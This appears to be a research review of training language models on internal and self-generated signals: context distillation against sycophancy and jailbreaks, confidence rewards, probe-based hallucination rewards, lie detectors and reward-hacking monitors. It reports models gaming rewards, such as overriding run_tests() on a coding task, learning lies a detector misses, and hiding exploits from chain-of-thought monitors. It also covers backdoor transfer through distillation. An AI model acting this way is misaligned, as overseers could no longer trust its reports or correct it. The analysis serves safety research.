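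But OPCT probably shares BCT's tendency to hide the cue. The teacher hasn't seen the user's opinion, so it gives a low probability to any sentence that mentions the opinion, and the student is penalized for writing such a sentence, even one that goes on to reject the opinion. None of the four sycophancy measures in the study would detect this. The penalty doesn't remove every mention, however. In one published example, gpt-oss-20b still remarked after OPCT that the user wanted an argument for D although D was wrong.

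### The jailbreak results and their cost

Both methods brought the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks close to zero. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model, and allowed each attacker up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new harmful requests. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded and how many problems the defended models could still solve on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

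| Model | Successful attacks: untrained | BCT | OPCT | MATH-500 accuracy: untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for BCT. The abstract reports that BCT defends successfully 87% of the time, compared with nearly 99% for OPCT. The introduction reports that the attacker breaks 87% of requests against BCT, and the results section gives the attacker's average success rate as 5%. The introduction's wording looks like a mistake, because the figures for individual models average 90% defended for BCT and 99.6% for OPCT.

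BCT stopped every attack on gpt-oss-20b, but this means little because the model could hardly solve maths problems afterwards. On the two Qwen models, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time after BCT and 0.6% of the time after OPCT.

The title's "minimal capability degradation" doesn't fit every model either. Using OPCT against jailbreaks lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points and its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 57.1% to 37.9%. BCT lowered the science score to 16.7%. Training against sycophancy did less damage. OPCT kept gpt-oss-20b within about 7 points of its original scores on three general tests, while BCT lowered them by 15 to 35 points.

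A third experiment reverses the prompts, giving the teacher information that the student lacks. The teacher's prompt might include the fact that children under two shouldn't eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student's contains only a request for a toddler's snack recipe. On types of hazard absent from the training data, OPCT led to more safe answers than fine-tuning on the teacher's text for two of three models, and about as many for the third. But the judge counted a flat refusal as a pass, although the teacher's instructions were to answer helpfully and add the warning. Llama 3.1 8B's score on related but harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81 out of 1 because it refused more of them.

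### Fresh text or probabilities?

BCT trains the student to reproduce the teacher's text, while OPCT compares probabilities on the student's own latest text. Han and colleagues credit the use of the student's own text, but their experiments change both who writes the text and what the student matches.

The jailbreak experiments also used different training settings for the two methods. BCT's learning rate was ten times OPCT's, and it trained on one fixed answer per request five to nine times. OPCT sampled three to eight new replies per request on every pass. The high learning rate and repeated training on about a hundred refusals could by themselves explain much of the damage to gpt-oss-20b. By contrast, Irpan and colleagues' BCT run on Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its score on a general exam by only about a point.

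One way to separate the effects is to keep the same probabilities as the target and vary only the text on which the student matches them. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues had already done this for ordinary distillation in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025).

### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

Tiapkin and colleagues define teacher hacking as a student model moving closer to its teacher while moving further from the truth. To measure this, they chose one model as an oracle and treated its probabilities as the truth. They trained a teacher on the oracle's responses, then distilled the teacher into a smaller student. In the main experiment, small T5 models summarised news articles. At each token, the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary.

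In one condition, the teacher wrote a single response to each prompt before training, and the student trained on this fixed set for up to 50 passes. On held-out prompts, the student's divergence from the teacher kept falling, while its divergence from the oracle fell during the first few passes and then rose. In the other conditions, either the teacher or the student wrote new responses on each pass, and the divergence from the oracle didn't start to rise.

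Every condition trained the student to match probabilities from the same teacher, so neither the signal's distance from the model nor the choice between matching and maximising can explain why only one condition led to gaming. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of the text. When they used a fifth of the prompts and five responses to each, the student's divergence from the teacher hardly changed, but its divergence from the oracle increased. Using more responses to each of the original prompts reduced both divergences.

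The teacher's fresh text prevented the problem just as the student's did, so the student doesn't have to write the text to avoid it. This suggests that some of OPCT's advantage against jailbreaks came from new text on each pass. New text explains less of the sycophancy result, because BCT made only one pass there, although it used each of the teacher's answers for almost three wrapped prompts on average.

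A real developer has no oracle, but may still be able to detect teacher hacking from the student's divergence from the teacher. With fresh text, this divergence followed a straight line when plotted against training time on logarithmic scales. With fixed text, it departed from that line at about the point where the student began to move away from the oracle. The experiments used small models, so it is unknown whether this warning sign appears in current models.

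Training a student on freshly generated text doesn't correct the faults of its teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a teacher that contained a deliberate backdoor, a trigger that makes it behave harmfully. When some training prompts included the trigger, a clean student learned the same behaviour. The student also got better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. Limiting the size of the log-ratios delayed the transfer in some settings but didn't reliably prevent it. Someone had to tamper with both the teacher and the prompts, so the experiment isn't evidence that backdoors arise by accident.

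### Copying the style of a solution

In self-distillation, a model with extra information in its prompt teaches the same model without it. OPCT's safety-fact experiment is one example. More often the extra information is a hint, an error message or a worked solution, and the aim is for the student to perform as though it had it too.

Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, a company's report on its own method, examines which tokens this signal affects. In one example, the researchers wrote a program with one syntax error, a single equals sign where the language needs two, and treated it as a small Qwen model's answer. When they included a note about the error in the prompt, the model's probabilities for the program's tokens changed mainly around the faulty line, which is where a developer would want them to change.

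A reference solution to a maths problem, by contrast, made the signal negative across almost all of the student's own solution, even when that solution was correct throughout, because the reference took another route or used other words. Training on such a signal pushes the student away from sound reasoning and towards the reference's phrasing. Gensyn describes this as a recurring failure in which the model copies the style of the assisted answer and not its reasoning. Some of the drop in loss then reflects only a change of wording.

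Its remedy is feedback that follows the student's own steps. A larger frozen model, QwQ-32B, repeats the correct steps almost word for word and rewrites the wrong ones in the student's style. In an experiment with 282 training problems, average accuracy over twelve attempts was 5 percentage points higher with this feedback than with reference solutions, and 16 points higher than with reinforcement learning on correct answers.

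The test set had only 30 problems, and Gensyn reports the best checkpoint for each measure, which tends to make every method look better than it is. The remedy also brings back a judge, because the probabilities the student matches now depend on a critic that reads the student's text and decides which steps are wrong.

### Why confidence rewards ignore correctness

Without a teacher, the only reference point is the model itself. Models are often less confident on questions they get wrong, so rewarding confidence might teach them to reason better. One common measure is entropy, which is zero when a model is certain. For two options, where A has probability p, it is

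H = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

If A's logit exceeds B's by z, the slope is

dH/dz = −z · p · (1 − p)

On the wrapped prompt, A leads by one point, which gives it a probability of 73%. The slope is −0.20, so entropy falls as A's lead grows, and minimising it takes A from 73% to 100%. On the clean prompt, where B has 95%, minimising entropy takes B to 100%. Swapping the labels A and B leaves entropy unchanged, so it contains no information about which answer is right. Like a matching loss, entropy has a minimum, but it reaches that minimum when the model is completely certain of any answer, right or wrong.

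Zhao, Kang and colleagues use a related measure called self-certainty in their work on learning without external rewards. It is the divergence of the model's probabilities from a uniform distribution U over the vocabulary, averaged over the tokens of a response:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL( U ‖ π )

With two options, this measure is 0.12 for a 73% to 27% split and 0.83 for a 95% to 5% split, whichever option is correct. It has no upper limit because it keeps growing as any token's probability approaches zero. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) points out that maximising it can therefore reinforce confidence in mistaken reasoning.

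Agreement with oneself seems more objective, but it leads to the same problem. The model answers a question many times, and a response earns 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens next. If the most common answer has a share p, the best policy for one round of training, with a KL penalty of weight β relative to the current policy, gives it the share

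p′ = p · exp(1/β) / ( p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p )

Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40%, the correct one at 35%, and others share the rest. At β = 1, the wrong answer rises to 64% after one round and 99% after five, while the correct one falls to about 0.6%. The penalty never pulls the model back to its starting point because each round begins from the policy produced by the last. Real updates make only part of this change at a time, but He and colleagues prove that they lead to the same result if the most common answer stays the same and each update increases its share.

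The analysis also covers entropy and other confidence rewards. Their common effect, called sharpening, is to raise the probability of the answer that was already most likely, which helps on questions where that answer was right.

### Early gains

The gains can be large at first. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained Qwen models on 7,500 maths problems with self-certainty as the only reward. They compared this with the same reinforcement learning algorithm rewarded for correct answers, and with a version rewarded for the most common answer. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters, in percent:

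| Reward | Competition maths (MATH500) | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |
| Most common answer | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |

Self-certainty produced most of the maths gain that training on correct answers did, without using any. It was also the only reward that improved programming, which none of these runs trained on. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with self-certainty scored 77.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% when trained on correct answers.

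Some of the improvement comes from following the format rather than reasoning better. The smallest model started at 9% on MATH500, largely because it produced repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts, and reached 53% after training. A Llama base model whose accuracy started near zero didn't improve. The training was also short, with the 3-billion-parameter run in the table lasting one pass over the data, or 58 updates.

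Zhao and colleagues also tested which model should measure the confidence. When a frozen copy of the original model measured it, the policy began inflating its confidence score after about 100 updates by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. When the current policy measured its own confidence, training stayed stable.

This result is useful beyond confidence training because OPCT also takes its signal from a frozen model's probabilities for the policy's text. In OPCT, the frozen model scores how probable the policy's tokens are, and the signal vanishes when the two models agree. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the frozen model scores how certain its own predictions are at each point. The policy can raise that score by writing text whose continuation is easy to predict, as the repetitive students in *Mismatch Matters* seem to have done. The two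 studies use different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that whether the policy was trained to match the frozen model or to maximise its certainty mattered more than the source of the signal.

Gaming got worse when training optimized the signal more directly. Self-certainty is differentiable, so a developer can put it in the loss, and the gradient then raises the score directly, regardless of the response's content. When Zhao and colleagues did this, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed, whereas reinforcement learning on the same quantity was stable.

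### Collapse in longer runs

Zhao et al. conclude that the updated scorer prevents reward hacking, but longer experiments by He et al. suggest that it only delays the problem. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on 17,000 maths problems with five such rewards, tuning the settings for each one separately. With the majority answer as the reward, the model at first matched or beat one trained on correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 updates, or about four passes over the data.

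Each reward failed differently. Multiplying token probabilities produced very brief answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Averaging entropy over tokens removes the bias towards short text but favours repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, entropy minimisation led the smallest model to output the same character for every prompt. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting declined most slowly, and neither method collapsed within the first pass over He and colleagues' data. This fits the stability Zhao and colleagues saw in their much shorter runs.

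He et al. also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, training changed whether its preferred answer was correct.

But sharpening on one problem can help with another. In a separate test, the researchers chose six problems on which the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Training on any one of them still led the model to the right answer on two unseen problems. A general increase in certainty helps wherever the right answer is already the model's most likely one, which may explain why accuracy rises before it falls. In the toy question, this would help with the clean prompt but hurt with the wrapped one.

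He et al. cite several earlier papers that report reward hacking or collapse, including *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025), which studies majority-vote rewards. A newer proposal, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), gives a positive reward only if a response's confidence holds up in enough comparisons with other responses, at several ranked levels of certainty. This is a stricter test of confidence, but all of its rewards still come from the model's own probabilities, so a mistake the model makes consistently and confidently could pass.

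He and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, and they recommend these rewards mainly for brief adaptation to a particular task. For longer training, they favour signals from outside the model, such as running a program or checking a proof. They ran preliminary experiments with one such reward, which relies on solutions being easier to check than to find, and performance kept improving without the collapse seen with confidence rewards. These checks are further from the model's computation than its output probabilities are, but the model can't pass them just by becoming more certain.

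## Experiments that reward or penalise a reading of the model's internal state

A computer can check a program or a proof directly, but a long factual answer, such as a biography, contains dozens of names, dates and citations that each have to be looked up. A language model with web search can do this, but it costs too much to run on the millions of responses that reinforcement learning needs. The model that wrote the answer may already hold some of the information, because its activations often differ between claims it has grounds for and claims it is making up. In a project that Goodfire published in February 2026, Prasad and colleagues used probes on such activations as a cheaper substitute for the search.

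### How the probes find and grade doubtful claims

The experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The model answered about 21,000 questions four times each, on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out around 5 million checkable claims in the answers and looked each one up twice. It found support for 65% of the claims and no support for 23%. The rest were unclear, or the two checks disagreed.

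Four probes learned from Gemini's labels. One marks where each claim starts and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination, meaning an unsupported statement presented as fact. The third grades attempted corrections, and the fourth grades retractions. All four read Gemma's residual stream at one or two layers. They use attention to combine the activations of many tokens, so they can compute more than a weighted sum, but the reward is still a single number.

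When the estimate for a claim reaches 70%, the training program prompts the policy in a separate context to maintain, correct or retract the claim in a short passage. The prompt states that a student wrote the answer and a grader flagged the claim. The correction probe then estimates the probability that the passage fixes the error without adding a new one, and the retraction probe estimates the probability that it withdraws the right part of the claim.

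Before training, Gemma handled its unsupported claims poorly. It maintained 39% of them, and only 15% of its corrections succeeded. Its retractions succeeded 69% of the time, but it used them for only 13% of the claims.

The probes supply only part of the reward. The original Gemma also judges the text, and incoherent passages earn −0.2 while vague ones earn 0. Passages that pass both checks earn the probe's estimate, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier, so they earn at most about two thirds as much as corrections. The objective also includes a KL penalty and an adjustable penalty that steers the policy towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions. It is therefore impossible to say how well the policy would have behaved with the probes alone.

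### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 held-out questions, but most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running after training. By their published counts, untrained Gemma wrote an average of 17.5 unsupported claims per answer, and the trained model without the probes running wrote 15.8, or 10% fewer.

The count fell to 9.6 when the probes flagged claims during writing and the system inserted the model's corrections into the text. After correcting itself once, the model made fewer errors in the rest of the answer. The corrections also resolved about 2.2 more claims than they spoiled, which leaves 7.4. A resolved claim still appears in the answer, followed by its correction, so the reader sees more false statements than one would expect from the 58%.

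The table compares several versions of the system with untrained Gemma. Some of the percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model without probes | 10% |
| Untrained model with probes and inserted corrections | 31% |
| Model fine-tuned on the reward probes' training data, with probes and inserted corrections | 39% |
| Trained model with probes and inserted corrections | 57% |
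| The same, choosing the best of 32 corrections | 58% |

More than half of the headline figure can be obtained without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added a good deal to that, and more than supervised fine-tuning on similar data did, although the fine-tuning result comes from a single run.

Scoring the first 300 updates with the probes cost about $3,818 in computing, or roughly 0.04 cents per passage. Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, or 3.5 cents per passage. But Gemini first had to label the roughly 660,000 passages used to train the two reward probes, which would have cost about $23,000 at the same rate. Including that expense cuts the saving on this run from ninetyfold to about thirteenfold, before counting the cost of looking up 5 million claims. Labelling is a one-off expense, so the saving would increase with longer training.

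Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's own written scores out of ten. For each flagged claim, they sampled 256 passages from the untrained model and used either the probes or the written scores to pick the best one. The passages picked with the probes resolved 34% of the hallucinations, and those picked with the written scores resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's written scores hallucinated more than before.

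This result seems to favour the closer signal, since both verdicts come from the same network, but the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's labels, while the judge was only prompted. A fairer comparison would use a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the same labels to write verdicts.

### Side effects

Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, and the largest drop was two points on MMLU. The trained model still made about 63 claims per answer, so it hadn't reduced its errors by making fewer claims. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers on qualities such as clarity and completeness, and picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

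The probes wrongly flag about one supported claim per answer. Untrained Gemma stood by its claim in 37% of these cases, but the trained model almost never did. The model earns no reward for standing by a claim, even a true one, so it scores best by accepting every flag. The 58% figure already subtracts the resulting damage, but the model hasn't learned to tell justified flags from wrong ones.

About 3% of answers with inserted corrections became erratic. In one, about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a detail and later wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

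These results come from the method's own developer. The same Gemini model labelled the probes' training data and counted the hallucinations at the end, so any consistent error in its fact-checking would affect both. The researchers audited samples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### A reward on text, computed from activations

The main design choice is to run the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The score for a passage y in context x is

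r(x, y) = probe( h_base(x, y) )

The probe and the frozen model stay fixed, so the policy's weights can affect the score only through the text it generates, y. The policy can't raise its score by rotating its own internal representations. In their summary, Prasad and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to write text that scores well and doesn't learn activations that fool the probes.

The argument rules out one kind of gaming but not another. With the context fixed, r depends only on the text, as a judge's score does, so the formula for the optimal policy under a judge still applies, with the probe's systematic errors in place of the judge's. In both cases, the policy samples text, a model processes it and a classifier scores it. By the definition of distance used here, the method belongs next to a judge's direct score, even though its judge is built from internal features.

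Goodfire's researchers write that changing behaviour turned out to be far easier than changing representations. But in their experiment, a change in the policy's representations couldn't raise the reward unless it also changed the text. The experiment doesn't test which of the two a policy would change if changing either alone could raise the reward.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the probes still work on the trained policy's own activations. They used the probes to choose among 32 passages, once with the frozen model's activations and once with the policy's. Both versions resolved about 55% of the flagged hallucinations. This is encouraging, but the test is weak because a single passage from the trained policy already resolved 52%, so choosing among 32 added only three points. For the untrained model, choosing among 32 had raised the rate from 17% to 31%. A probe that had lost much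 of its accuracy might therefore have passed the same test. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer optimisation could still lead to evasion.

### High scores and failed tasks in robot control

An internal signal can also be easy to raise but have little to do with success. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* studies Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot by generating short sequences of movements. A sparse autoencoder split the model's activations into features, some of which tracked the task or the phase of a movement. In a small pilot, some also correlated with whether the robot succeeded.

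The researchers used these features as a reward without changing any weights. They generated several candidate movements, scored each by its features and chose the best. The chosen movements had much higher scores than random ones, but the robot completed only one of four test episodes, no better than with random movements or randomly chosen features. Unmodified Octo completed all four, and the researchers' sampling procedure completed three without the feature scores.

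Four episodes are too few to show that the selection did harm, but they show no benefit from a large rise in the internal score. Either causal or extremal Goodhart could explain the lack of benefit.

### Lie detectors when lying pays

Goodfire's experiment did not reward the policy for hallucinating. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies the harder case, in which the reward favours the behaviour the detector is meant to prevent.

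Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. Their detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the probe on 5% of the data and used it only to help label the rest.

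The labels imitate low-cost human labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless an alarm prompts them to check more closely. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an undetected lie beats the truth in 73% of comparisons. A detected lie beats the truth in 5% of comparisons according to the paper, though its stated rewards imply 12%.

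Cundy and Gleave then trained policies in two ways on the same labels. One was DPO, which learns from the fixed pairs of answers. The other was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy writes several answers to each question and a reward model scores them against one another. GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time, decided which of the resulting answers were lies. These are three of the policies, each tested on 100 questions:

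| Training | Lies the detector catches during labelling | Policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying increased abruptly when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. Below that level, policies lied in response to most questions, and the detector usually missed their lies. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

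A calculation shows that the GRPO policies had adapted to the detector. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, a policy that lies indiscriminately receives an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, while an honest policy receives 1. Indiscriminate lying is therefore better rewarded than honesty only if t is below one third. At t = 57% such a policy would receive 0.29, yet the trained policy lied 93% of the time. It must have learned to tell the lies the detector would miss from those it would catch. A policy can learn this under GRPO because it tries several answers to each question and receives a score for each, whereas DPO supplies one fixed pair per question.

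A strong KL penalty also led to more honest answers. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the share of lies fell towards zero as the penalty increased. With a very weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and they became increasingly formulaic. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

The better detector held up surprisingly well. In the formula for the optimal policy, a one-point reward advantage at the study's default β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of an undetected lie against the truth by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GRPO rescales its rewards, so this is only a rough guide, but even very rare undetected lies should eventually have become dominant. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model didn't register the few lies that had escaped detection. When they used a more powerful reward model, trained on the exact rewards, policies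 generally lied more at the same detector accuracy.

An imperfect copy of the signal was therefore harder to game than a precise one. This conflicts with the distance hypothesis and with Lee and colleagues' finding that a judge's direct score works better than a reward model. In their case, the extra step of training a reward model lost accurate information about quality, whereas here it lost information about where the detector fails.

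The experiment also shows that using a frozen copy does not prevent all evasion. Cundy and Gleave's detector reads the original model's activations, so their policies couldn't evade it by changing their own representations either, but they did evade it through the text they generated. Goodfire's policy did not, probably because its reward included no bonus for the unwanted behaviour. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two experiments also differ in the behaviour, the probes and the length of training.

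The detector still had some use. Lies from the policy trained with the 57% detector scored just below the alarm threshold, but many scored far above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but caused more false alarms. The DPO policy would have had many more false alarms because most of its answers were honest.

These results come from one dataset, and the models had already received training in honesty. The results showed no clear trend with model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to have more accurate detectors, but expect larger reward models to learn a detector's gaps from fewer examples. They also doubt that developers of frontier models would accept a KL penalty as strong as the one that kept the policies honest in these experiments.

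Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a related problem in 2025 with penalties on written reasoning. As Cundy and Gleave summarise the work, a monitor read the policy's reasoning during training, and the reward penalised plans to exploit the task. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor, but some of the exploitation continued without being mentioned in the reasoning. Written reasoning is text, so this monitor was no closer to the network than an ordinary judge. The policy learned to evade it even though it could read a step that comes before the answer.

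### How fast does a detector wear out?

These results fit Yudkowsky's warning that training against a detector also selects for what it misses. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, he allows that researchers with a century and unlimited retries could solve every problem on the list, but he argues that nobody will have simple, robust solutions ready for the first attempt that matters.

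One reply is that the warning is correct, but its importance depends on how often training rewards honesty compared with evasion. Suppose a policy lies in half of 1,000 answers, and a detector catches 95% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers. It passes 495 honest answers and 25 lies, so rewarding these answers initially rewards honesty almost twenty times as often as evasion. A detector that catches only 57% of the lies passes 215 of them along with the same 495 honest answers, and the ratio falls to just over two to one.

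The ratio describes only the start of training. If undetected lies receive the same reward as honest answers, neither becomes more common relative to the other. If they receive more, their share grows with every round, and a better detector only gives the developer more time. The reply is therefore strongest where the policy has no separate incentive to misbehave.

Neel Nanda makes a similar distinction in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that gradient descent usually takes the easiest path. If breaking the detector is the only way to do well on the task, the detector has to be very robust. If good behaviour also earns a high score, the detector only has to be harder to break than the good behaviour is to learn. He would expect more success from shaping how a model generalises than from opposing something the rest of the objective rewards.

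Nanda worries more about retraining a probe every hundred steps to keep up with the policy than about keeping it frozen. Each new probe finds where the property has moved, and training then pushes it out of there too, which may leave a model whose states no probe can read. If the probe stays frozen, he thinks a developer could probably train a new one afterwards to find the property. One commenter objects that a model that only moved its representations in response to the first probe will probably keep them readable the next time, so retraining the probe is no riskier than using the first one. Nanda replies that repeated retraining puts far more pressure on the model to make its representations unreadable.

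Opinions also differ on whether it helps to keep the gradient from passing through the probe. Nanda is less concerned about training that does this. Another commenter on his essay suspects it is worse, at least for a probe on the policy's own activations. The commenter thinks a gradient through one probe will mostly make that probe unreliable, while a policy that learns by trial and error not to trigger the probe may learn something that also defeats other probes. Both views are guesses, and Nanda lists the question among those that need experiments.

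### Choosing what the model learns from a gradient

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath, proposes using interpretability to inspect each training update before applying it and to keep only the wanted parts. This method does not score the model's behaviour. In the essay's example, a model trained on maths solutions written in the style of a pirate gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate.

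A sparse autoencoder supplies a set of directions dᵢ in activation space, each with a description such as "pirate speech". If aᵢ(t) is how strongly feature i is active at token t, and g(t) is the gradient at that point in the residual stream, the feature's part in the update is roughly

average over t of aᵢ(t) · ⟨ dᵢ , g(t) ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. A developer, or a second model with a written constitution, could then accept the maths and refuse the pirate speech.

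According to the essay, simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the texts still reward pirate speech and the model learns to represent it another way. The unmonitored directions caused the same problem. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid it by not "fighting backprop", and that training hasn't led to a way around them in Goodfire's experiments so far. The essay's example is the hallucination project, but that project used a probe as a reward and didn't filter gradients, so its results aren't evidence that the filter works.

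A filter of this kind has no score for a policy to maximise, which removes the most obvious reason for gaming. But if the autoencoder misses an unwanted lesson in the data, or the feature's description is wrong, the filter will let the lesson through and the developer will believe the model never learned it.

### The price of a lost monitor

Even critics who expect training on internal signals to improve behaviour may oppose it, because the developer loses an independent check for misalignment. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary training produces an aligned model in 80% of runs, a misaligned model that the detector catches in 18%, and a misaligned model that it misses in 2%. If the developer discards every model the detector catches and tries again, the final model is misaligned in 2 of 82 cases, or 2.4%, compared with 20% without the check.

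Now suppose that training on the detector raises the share of aligned models to 95% but makes the other 5% undetectable. Training has improved, yet the risk of releasing a misaligned model has doubled. In general, the share of undetected bad models after training on the detector has to be smaller than

p_missed / ( 1 − p_caught )

where both probabilities refer to ordinary training. The comparison assumes that the developer really would discard the models that fail, and not just adjust the training until they pass.

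Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step, but a final audit runs only once and can use slower, more thorough methods, including AI agents that investigate the model's internals. Goodfire acknowledges that the tools may not be independent, since the most successful ones share assumptions about how networks represent concepts. If one tool misses a representation, the others may also miss it.

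Nanda likewise expects that some tools could survive when others break, though he stresses that nobody has settled this. He also questions how much there is to lose, because he knows of no lie detector he trusts and regards the use of interpretability in developers' safety reports as experimental. A critic in the comments answers that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. The critic expects companies to adopt any method that seems to stop reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it hides the problem, which nobody could do without a detector kept out of training.

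## Experiments that use internal readings to correct a flawed output reward

A developer can keep an output reward that has known loopholes and use an internal reading only to correct it. In 2024, for example, researchers used a probe inside a reward model to penalise sycophantic answers. A judge that reads the response can make the same kind of correction, so a fair test should use both the internal reading and the judge to correct the same flawed reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) ran this comparison in *Steering RL Training*, on a coding task with one deliberate loophole.

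### One loophole and several monitors

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. A response earned 3 points if its program passed every test, plus 0.5 points for the right format. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the program. If the program defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real tests, so the model could decide whether its own program passed.

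A response counts as gaming if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones. Before training, the model gamed the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. It found the loophole within about 100 updates in every run, and after 200 updates it gamed 79% of the test problems. In another 14% of responses, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

The researchers then added monitors to flag responses that looked like gaming. One was a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose instructions listed replaced tests among the examples of gaming. Another was a probe trained on labelled responses from models that already used the exploit. For comparison, they also used a perfect monitor, which checked responses against the real tests, and versions of it that were right 90% or 70% of the time. They either subtracted 3 points for a flagged response or used what they call screening, which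 leaves the response out of the update. They ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | Penalty of 3 points | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | about 0% gaming | 0.9% gaming |
| Probe | 0% gaming | gaming took over in 1 of 3 runs |
| Judge | no run above 20% gaming | gaming took over in 2 of 3 runs |

Most runs ended with either almost no gaming or 40–60%, so three runs give only a rough idea of how often a method fails. The researchers can't fully explain why the model trained with the perfect monitor learned to solve more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Training with the judge reduced programming ability significantly more than training with the probe, probably because the judge flagged so many honest answers.

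### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the monitor catches a share q of exploits and subtracts P points each time. An exploit then earns, on average,

3.5 − q · P

An honest attempt that fails earns 0.5. With q = 90% and P = 3, an exploit earns 0.8, so training favors exploits over honest attempts that fail, as most do on hard problems. Gaming took over this way in one of the three runs with the 90% accurate monitor. For exploits to earn less than honest failures, P must exceed 3/q, which is 3.33 here. But a larger penalty also takes more reward away from honest solutions that the monitor flags by mistake.

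The formula doesn't determine what happens in a particular run. The other two runs with the same monitor escaped, and so did the runs with the judge's penalty, although the judge caught only 85–95% of exploits. A monitor may catch the few exploits a model tries early on, so that training never reinforces them.

The probe classified only 80% of responses correctly during training, yet it prevented gaming better than the monitor, which was 90% accurate. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may detect early signs of gaming. A simpler explanation is that the 80% figure barely measures how many exploits the probe would have missed. Each run with the probe's penalty contained at most three exploits among 51,200 responses, so nearly all the probe's errors were false alarms.

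The probe still did better than the judge overall. But as in Prasad and colleagues' comparison, it had learned from labelled examples, while the judge had only instructions.

### Monitors that don't know the exploit

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per setting and 400 updates. It also removed the monitors' knowledge of the exploit. The judge, the much larger open model Qwen3 235B, received only a general description of reward hacking, and the probe learned from examples of deception and sycophancy in unrelated tasks.

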